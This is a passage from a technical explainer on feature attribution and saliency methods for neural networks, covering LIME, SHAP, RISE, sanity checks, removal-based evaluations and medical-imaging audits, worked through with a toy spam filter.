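2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels. The result is a mask M, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (unchanged).
3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the model and record the score f.
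4. Repeat this with N masks and compute, for each pixel,

attribution ≈ (1 / (N·p)) · Σ f(image × Mₖ) · Mₖ(pixel)

where p is the average value of a mask, here ½. The attribution is approximately the average score of the masked images in which the pixel was visible.

The masks are made from a coarse grid because switching pixels on and off independently would produce speckled images, which can make a network's output erratic, and would allow too many possible masks to sample well. In one example, a network detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. Because the masks are random, some maps also have bright spots in the background that more masks might have removed.

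### LIME: fitting a weighted sum

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small surrogate model to the scores of altered images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it two years before they published anchors. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into d regions of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Switch random regions off by filling them with grey or with their average colour. Record each altered image as a list z of ones (on) and zeros (off).
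3. Run the model on each altered image to get its score f(z).
4. Give each altered image a weight π(z) that falls as it becomes less like the original.
5. Find the weighted sum g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d·z_d that minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², usually with a penalty on large or numerous coefficients.

The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the attributions. A common choice of weight is π(z) = exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of regions switched off and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.

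Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits. Switching regions on and off cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. And if the score depends on combinations of regions, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well, even near the original image. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits and showing the result to the user.

### Shapley values and SHAP

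The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the change in score from the reference input. Start from the reference, add the parts one at a time in some order, and credit each part with the change it causes. The Shapley value of a part is its average credit over all possible orders:

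φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here n is the number of parts, S runs over every set of parts that excludes i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to model explanations under the name SHAP. They proved that among explanations that add up one number per part, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

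- Local accuracy, another name for completeness: the attributions add up to the change in score from the reference.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall.

They also asked people to divide credit in simple stories. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, one dollar for each question the best scorer got right. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find the division fair, which bears more on plausibility than on faithfulness.

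The exact calculation requires the score of every set of parts, and the number of sets doubles with each additional part. The usual approximation is to average the credits over randomly drawn orders. In the spam filter, each order gives "free" either 0 or 2 points, depending on whether "prize" came first. After 100 random orders, the estimate for "free" is typically off by about 0.1, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

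Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP obtains the same values from a weighted fit like LIME's, but with different weights and no penalty. The fit has to match the scores of the full and empty inputs exactly. Among the other inputs, those that are nearly full or nearly empty get the most weight. With 20 parts, an input with one part present has a weight of 0.05, and one with ten present has a weight of about 0.000001. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, Kernel SHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling orders of the parts did.

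### How many times the model has to run

The first three rows give the settings that Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare methods on images of 224 × 224 pixels. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, and the model runs once more on the original image.

| Method | Setting | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, moved 8 pixels at a time | 442 |
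| LIME | random combinations of superpixels | 1,000 |
| RISE | random masks | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network |
| Kernel SHAP | single pixels of a handwritten digit | 50,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 20 regions | 1,048,576 |

Lundberg and Lee also used 50,000 model runs for LIME in their digit test, so the figure in that row mainly reflects the large number of single pixels. A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass.

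Faster hardware has made removal methods more practical. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network with LIME took about ten minutes in 2016. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) needed 4.4 seconds for a later version of the network. Running the network on the altered images still takes most of the time, and according to *BayLIME* (2020), using fewer runs to save time makes repeated explanations less consistent.

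### The spam filter under each method

The spam filter is small enough that we can compute all of these attributions exactly. Its score is s = 2·x1·x2 + x3, and the message contains "free", "prize" and "click", so the score is 3. The reference for each word is its absence.

| Method | "free" | "prize" | "click" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| RISE, all eight masks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
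| Linear model, all eight inputs weighted equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Exact decision rule | needed | needed | plays no part | – |

Like gradient times input, occlusion counts the 2 points from "free" and "prize" twice, so its values add up to 5. Shapley values count them once and divide them equally between the two words, as integrated gradients do with an empty baseline. RISE gives each word an average score rather than a contribution. A word that the filter ignored would get 1, the average over all eight inputs, so only differences between words are informative.

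The linear model gives the same attributions as the Shapley values here, but it would not for a larger interaction. If three words added 3 points only when all three were present, each would have a Shapley value of 1 but a coefficient of 0.75. Even for the original filter, the linear model, g = −½ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃, is off by half a point on every input. With the threshold of 2, it would flag only messages with all three words, which makes "click" essential.

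The choice of weights determines how LIME divides an interaction, and its usual weights give different results from equal weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proved in *GLIME* that using the usual weights is equivalent to keeping each part with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weighting all samples equally. Without a penalty, the spam filter's attributions are then (2q, 2q, 1). When σ is very large, q is close to ½ and the attributions are close to the equal-weight result, (1, 1, 1). When σ is very small, q is close to 1 and they are close to occlusion's (2, 2, 1). Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe occlusion and Shapley values as special cases of LIME.

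These methods all explain the score, so none of them gives "click" an attribution of 0, even though it never changes the decision. Removal methods can explain the decision instead by treating "flagged" as 1 and "not flagged" as 0. Occlusion then gives (1, 1, 0) and Shapley values give (½, ½, 0), so "click" gets 0 from both. But a filter that flagged any message containing "free" or "prize" would get the same Shapley values for this message, so they don't show whether both words are needed or either is enough. The anchor {free, prize} and the original decision table do show this. Occlusion would give the other filter (0, 0, 0), since removing either word leaves the other.

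Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the change in score and which treat features separately when the model does. For moderately complex networks, these attributions can be no better than random guessing at predicting whether a small increase in a feature raises the score. For example, a one-feature model with the score x·(1 − x) scores 0 at both the reference x = 0 and the input x = 1, so the attribution has to be 0, even though raising x slightly above 1 would lower the score.

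The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model to find out. For the spam filter, the table of decisions for all eight inputs already shows whether "click" can change a decision.

### Why repeated runs of LIME disagree

LIME samples its altered images at random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. Tan and colleagues used it to explain a network's predictions for 100 photographs, with ten different random seeds for each. With the default settings and over 2,000 samples, two runs typically shared about 11 of their 20 most important regions. The average overlap, calculated as the number of regions in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 0.4.

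Most of the samples had almost no weight. With the default σ of 0.25 and 20 regions, an altered image with half its regions off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only images with at most one region off have much more weight, and the chance of drawing one is about 2 in 100,000. The penalty on large coefficients therefore dominates the fit and pushes all the attributions towards zero. With 2,048 samples, the fitted sum explained almost none of the variation in the scores.

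Tan and colleagues proposed drawing samples close to the original image instead of weighting them afterwards, and reported stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. But their formula implies that, at the default σ, each region is off in only about one sample in ten million. A few hundred samples would then almost certainly all be copies of the original image, so runs would agree regardless of which regions matter. Increasing σ makes LIME itself more stable, but it also changes the attributions, as the spam filter shows.

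The same problem occurs with tables of measurements. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run.

The way LIME divides the image also affects how consistent its results are between runs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents by type. The correlation between the rankings from repeated runs averaged 0.43 with Quickshift, a common method for finding superpixels, and 0.79 with SLIC, another such method. With a plain 4 × 4 grid it was 0.98, because there were only 16 attributions to estimate.

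A stable explanation can still miss what the network uses. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and networks learn to rely on them. When Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 documents with boxes around the text as regions, it ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC regions, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents and averaged about 39th in the other 10. The SLIC regions tended to merge the small code with the background. A cell covering a sixteenth of the page is also too large to isolate such a code, even if the cell's ranking is consistent.

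### What to put in place of a removed region

Deleting the word "free" from a message leaves an ordinary message, but a region removed from an image has to be filled with something, and the choice of filling affects what the saliency map measures. A grey or black filling shows how the score would change if a flat patch covered the region. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the rough colours and shapes, which are often enough for a good classifier to recognise a small region. A filling produced by a generative model shows how the score would change if the region contained something that fits the surroundings.

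A model can treat the flat patches used to cover parts of an image as evidence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and found that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, increasingly classified the photographs as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, its predictions had little to do with the original. When they ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the regions it ranked highest agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

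The problem can also affect medical images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan, but classified the scan as healthy when irrelevant parts were blacked out, even though the tumour was still fully visible. An explanation based on such outputs would show the irrelevant parts as helping to detect the tumour.

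There are several remedies that leave the filling itself alone:

- Vision transformers can drop the tokens for a region and process only the rest. Jain and colleagues found that their transformer kept its original answer much longer than the ResNet did. Its LIME maps do not depend on a fill colour, because there is none.
- Developers can train a network on partly blacked-out images. This makes its answers more reliable when regions are missing, but the explanation then describes the retrained network.
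- Sridhar and colleagues fit a small linear correction to the model's outputs, so that its answer for a masked image matches its answer for the full one. This takes little computation and works without access to the network's interior. But the training also rewards the answer "tumour" for images in which the mask covers the tumour, so the correction may hide some of the dependence that an explanation should reveal.

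Lindl and colleagues tried to improve how removed regions are filled. They ran LIME on a photograph that a network classified as "band-aid", once with each of eight simple fill colours, such as black or the average colour of neighbouring regions. None of the eight maps ranked the band-aid as the most important region. A fill colour close to the original changes the image little, and the outline of the filled region can reveal what was there. When they used LaMa, a generative model that fills gaps in photographs, the band-aid ranked first.

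They also compared three fillings on larger sets of images. The realism score measures how much the altered images differ from real photographs in the features a classifier computes, so lower is better. Agreement between runs ranges from 0 to 1 and covers only the ten regions with the largest average attributions, so it is not comparable with the overlap of 0.4 above.

| Filling | Realism score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
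|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the region | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill, an older generative model | 56.5 | 0.723 | about 9 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 | about 12 |

DeepFill's images were less realistic than those filled with flat colour, so a generative model does not guarantee natural images. LaMa sometimes redrew what had been removed. For example, it redrew three rose hips from a few pixels left around their edges. Removing a slightly larger area prevented this but also erased parts of neighbouring regions.

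Even a perfect generative model may restore a removed part if the rest of the input makes it likely. Lundberg and Lee likewise defined SHAP using the expected score given the parts that are present, although their practical approximations usually treat the parts as independent. In the earlier mailbox of 1,000 messages, 30 contain both "free" and "prize", 20 contain only "free", and none contains only "prize". Leaving "click" aside, suppose a program removes "free" from a message with both words and fills the gap realistically. Every message with "prize" also has "free", so the program puts "free" back and the score does not fall. Occlusion therefore gives "free" 0, and it gives "prize" 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.57 for "free" and 1.37 for "prize".

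These values depend on the mailbox as well as the filter. A different filter with the score 2·x2, which never checks for "free", gives every message in the mailbox the same score as the original filter does, so it would get the same attributions, including 0.57 for "free". Deleting words would distinguish the two filters, but only by testing a message that contains "prize" without "free", and the mailbox has no such message.

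## Testing whether saliency maps show what the model used

An image network has no complete table of scores like the spam filter's, so researchers test saliency methods indirectly. Some researchers damage the network and check whether the map changes. Others remove the highlighted pixels and check whether the score falls, or train a network on images where only a known region reveals the answer.

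### Randomising the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights remained. At each step, they compared the new map with the original.

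In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. The networks matched these labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot show how the images relate to their labels.

Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Even a single convolutional layer with random weights can produce such outlines. In a uniform area of the image, neighbouring units are active in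 the same pattern, so the gradient is the same throughout, but at an edge the pattern changes. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may therefore take it as evidence about the network, although it comes from the photograph.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible in maps of absolute values after several steps of randomisation, but when the maps kept their signs, their correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The spam filter shows how this can happen. If random weights change its score to −1.5·x1·x2 + 0.5·x3, gradient times input for the message with all three words changes from (2, 2, 1) to (−1.5, −1.5, 0.5). "Click" now ranks above the other two words when signs are kept, but "free" and "prize" still have the largest absolute values.

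Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by this test. Most of them had also helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their first objection concerns the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. It compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

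(2·cov(A, B) + c) / (var(A) + var(B) + c)

where A and B are matching patches and c is a constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about 0 and the factor is small, which counts as a large change. A method that ignored the network and returned noise would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

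Binder and colleagues also argued that a network with random upper layers keeps part of its old behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. A ResNet keeps even more of its old behaviour because some of its connections skip over layers. When the researchers randomised a single layer of a ResNet, the class scores still correlated with the original ones.

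Binder and colleagues ran their own test, in which they covered the most highlighted regions with blurred patches. The class probability fell faster with maps from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with maps from gradients or integrated gradients. This is consistent with the earlier result, because guided backpropagation marks visible detail, and a trained classifier probably relies on much of that detail. The map can therefore be accurate for this network even if it would look the same for any other. The objection about intact lower layers does not apply once every layer is random, and the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even then. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should depend on the weights. The randomization test can therefore identify a method that ignores them, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

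### Deletion and insertion curves

The paper that introduced RISE also popularized the deletion and insertion tests. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from an image, starting with the most highlighted, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. If the map is good, the probability should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. In the insertion test, the program starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

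The two tests can favour opposite maps. "Free" and "prize" are interchangeable in the spam filter, so when a message contains all three words, there are only three different ways to rank them.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize, click | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 3.5 |
| free, click, prize | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 2.5 |
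| click, free, prize | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 3.5 |

The ranking with "click" in the middle does best on deletion and worst on insertion. Once "free" is gone, "prize" adds nothing to the score, so removing "click" next lowers it faster. During insertion, "free" adds nothing until "prize" is back. Neither result means that "click" is more important than "prize".

As with removal methods, altering the photographs can itself cause the network to misclassify them. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, a classifier may label the image "balloon". They used a blurred background for insertion to reduce this risk, but kept flat colour for deletion because small blurred regions often remain recognisable. A steep deletion curve can therefore mean either that the map marked the pixels the network used or that the flat patches themselves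 disrupted the classification.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop comes from such confusion. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.5% accuracy, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

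Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network before measuring accuracy:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most highlighted pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

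Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They deliberately ranked the useless features first. As they removed features in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

On three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants of it, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better than random.

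ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one that produced the maps, which limits what it can reveal. If two regions carry the same information and the original network used only one, the new network can learn to use the other when the first is removed. Accuracy then stays high even though the map was right.

Another problem is that the holes themselves can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. To test how much the holes reveal, the researchers trained a network on only their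 shapes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

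The better filling made the results more consistent. Eight saliency methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most highlighted pixels first and once by removing the least highlighted first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a fixed colour, and 0.58 with the new filling and no retraining. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so ROAD skips the retraining. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, while ROAR took 65 minutes. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together, uses ROAD to avoid both retraining and the artefacts of deletion and insertion.

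Tests that agree with each other can still share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels without using the network to choose them. When they removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random, retrained networks were 71% accurate. When they removed a random rectangle covering half the photograph, accuracy was 28%. Scattered missing pixels are easier to infer from their neighbours than a missing block is.

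They then blurred saliency maps before running the tests. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about what the network used. Yet the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Maps that mark compact areas therefore score better on both tests. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects.

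### Planting the evidence

In all these removal tests, nobody knows what the network used. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built datasets that let them find out. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and randomly relabelled each photograph as one of two classes, so that nothing in the original image could predict the label. Then they altered part of every photograph in one class, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours. A network that is right about more than 95% of new photographs must be relying on the alteration.

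The random labels are essential. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), also used images in which the more important features were supposed to be known. It reported that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues objected that if an object and its background both predict the label, a network can rely on either one alone, so the benchmark's designers cannot be sure which it used.

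They trained 100 networks, of which 70 passed the 95% mark. A faithful map should place nearly all of its attribution in the region where the alteration can appear, even for photographs without the alteration, because its absence identifies their class. None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in that region. But the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that spread its attribution evenly would have averaged 40%.

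SHAP worked best on watermarks, and better on large ones than on small ones. But people need the most help with artefacts they would not notice themselves. The maps also often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, can cover a watermark but cannot add one where there was none.

Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before explaining a real network, by training another network that must use a known feature and checking that the chosen method finds it. A failure is more informative than a pass, because the method has missed the only feature that mattered. A method that passes may still fail on a network that combines many features.

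### What attributions cannot reveal about small changes

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. According to a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, such predictions can be no better than guessing if the attributions come from integrated gradients, SHAP or any other complete and linear method. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that at least some of the baseline values lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which a ReLU network can represent.

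Intuitively, an attribution depends on the baseline, which may be far from the input, while the question is how the model responds to changes near the input. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income, with a baseline of zero income and a baseline score of 0. In one model, the score rises by 0.02 for every $1,000, so an applicant with $50,000 scores 1. In another, it rises by 0.05 per $1,000 up to $30,000 and then falls by 0.025 per $1,000, so the same applicant also scores 1. By completeness, the attribution is 1 in both models, but a raise would increase the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second. A third model could match the first at all incomes near $50,000 but give people with no income a score of 3, which would make the attribution −2.

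Linearity extends this argument to models with many features, because the bank's formula could be one term in a longer sum. Now suppose someone has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls. Let a be the probability of a correct answer when it rises, and b the probability when it falls, each for the model on which that person does worst. The theorem says that

a + b ≤ 1

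Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so no way of reading the attribution beats these.

Attributions might be more reliable on real networks than in this worst case. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, on subjects such as wine and credit applications, and three image collections. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output much. They then checked these predictions by running the networks on slightly changed inputs.

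SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On the tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, possibly because those networks had learned simpler functions. On the images, no method was much better than guessing.

The remedy is to skip the attribution and run the model on changed inputs. For a single feature, suppose a change in the score of at least ε matters, the feature can vary over a range δ, and the score changes at most L times as fast as the feature. After n runs at random points in the range, the chance of detecting such a change is

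1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible, but a whole photograph would need too many.

Attributions still have several uses despite the theorem. Those from integrated gradients or SHAP remain valid shares of the difference between the score and the baseline score. In a linear model, attributions do show the effect of changing a feature, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The proof also requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not cover inputs like those of the spam filter, where a word is either present or absent.

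People often want attributions to be robust, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions, and to show someone how to change a decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that no single method can always do both. Suppose a model accepts measurements below 10 or above 20, and a person can change theirs by at most 5. Someone at 15.1 has to raise theirs to be accepted and someone at 14.9 has to lower it, so useful attributions must differ sharply between two people with nearly identical measurements.

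### Medical images and doctors' outlines

Medicine seems to have an easier test, because a doctor can outline the disease and a researcher can check whether the map marks the same place. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays and found that the maps located disease less accurately than a radiologist did. *MedicalPatchNet*, a more recent chest X-ray study, used two common measures of how well a map matches an outline. The hit rate is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the outline. The other measure divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover.

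Neither measures faithfulness. Suppose one network detects cancer from the tumour and another relies on a stamp in the corner of the scan. A method that always marks the most conspicuous lump gets full marks on both networks, although it is wrong about the second. A perfectly faithful method gets full marks on the first and none on the second, so its average score is lower. Agreement with an outline is evidence that a map is plausible, but it can show whether a network relies on the right region only if the map is already known to be faithful.

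Medical researchers therefore also use removal tests, and they face the same difficulties as with photographs. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They deleted patches by replacing them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's computations. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for three of the saliency methods and for patches deleted in random order. Lower values are better.

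| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the test hardly distinguishes any method from a random order, and HiResCAM appears slightly worse than random. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, so deleting almost anything disturbed the network. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than random. Whether Grad-CAM or gradient-weighted rollout does better depends on the replacement, but the differences are small.

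Poolpol and colleagues point out another unfair comparison. Grad-CAM's maps are specific to one class and attention rollout's are not, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage when the test tracks the probability of that class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. To average the maps, they also had to drop the signs of the gradients, so the averaging may not account for the whole change.

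The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and a more accurate one might produce a different ranking. Still, most of the class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion results differed widely, so a map that looks right to a doctor may do poorly on a deletion test. A change to the image that is too small to see can also alter the map without changing the prediction.

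*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) shows how much checking it takes to interpret a simple difference in hit rates. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. In an audit of 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, the brightest point of Grad-CAM's map fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of views of non-dense breasts but 44% of views of dense ones. Integrated gradients and occlusion had similar gaps.

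The audit first compared these rates with chance, since a random point is more likely to hit a large lesion in a small breast. Chance does not explain the gap, because a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. For a finer measure, Jaheen divided the average saliency per pixel in the lesion by that in the rest of the breast and took the base-2 logarithm. A uniform map scores 0 bits whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. Scores were lower in dense breasts by 0.86 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.62 for integrated gradients and 1.27 for occlusion.

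Two controls tested where the gap came from. The first was a map, made without a network, that marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the images themselves could account for some of the gap. The three saliency methods had larger gaps, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction for the number of tests. The second control replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, for Grad-CAM and in part for integrated gradients. The gap disappeared, so it depended on what the networks had learned.

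The two groups also had different cancers. Calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that all three methods located poorly, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in non-dense breasts. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases removed most of the gap for Grad-CAM, all of it for integrated gradients and about half for occlusion. The remaining gap for occlusion came mainly from one of the three network designs and was no longer significant when the adjustment could differ between methods. The adjustment may remove too much, because density can affect which kinds of cancer radiologists find.

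Jaheen also measured how much the networks relied on the lesions, without using saliency maps. Jaheen filled in each lesion with values from the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the cancer score dropped, and subtracted the average drop from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, even after adjustment for the type of case. Some of the maps that missed a cancer may therefore have correctly shown that the network was using something else.

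## Highlighting words behind a text classification

To test whether a word matters to a classifier, a program has to delete or replace it, because a word can't be dimmed slightly the way a pixel can. Either change can alter the meaning of the rest of the text. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "not good" a 90% probability of being negative, "good" 10%, "not" 70%, and "not bad" 20%. Deleting "not" from "not good" lowers the probability by 80 percentage points. Deleting "good" lowers it by 20, but replacing "good" with "bad" lowers it by 70. The importance of "good" therefore depends on what, if anything, replaces it, and highlighting the two words in any shade can't show that they work as a pair.

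### From scores to highlighted words

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to single words instead of image patches. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) measures a word's importance by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the class the model chose for the full text. A text of n words takes n extra runs of the model.

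Gradients are faster, but they need numbers to work on. The first layer of a text network replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. A program can compute the gradient with respect to each number e₁, e₂ and so on, multiply it by that number, and add up the products:

importance of a token ≈ Σₖ eₖ · ∂P/∂eₖ

Gradient times input, summed over a word's embedding, estimates the effect of setting the whole embedding to zero. No word has an embedding of all zeros, but Feng and colleagues found that this shortcut picked the same words for removal as running the model without each word in turn. Programs also sum integrated gradients over the embedding.

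The summing also affects the randomisation test, in which an object's outline can survive in image maps from integrated gradients. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on a sentiment classifier, the similarity between the highlights before and after randomisation fell to about zero. They give two reasons: embeddings have no visible shape for the multiplication to copy, and the positive and negative products tend to cancel in the sum. However, they measured similarity differently for images and text. By rank correlation, the image maps also changed almost completely, so the difference between images and text is mainly in the outlines that a person can see.

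A program also needs a rule for how many words to highlight. In the spam message, leave-one-out on the score gives "free", "prize" and "click" values of 2, 2 and 1, the same as occlusion. Marking the top two words highlights "free" and "prize", while marking every word with a value above zero also highlights "click".

### Deleting the words that seem not to matter

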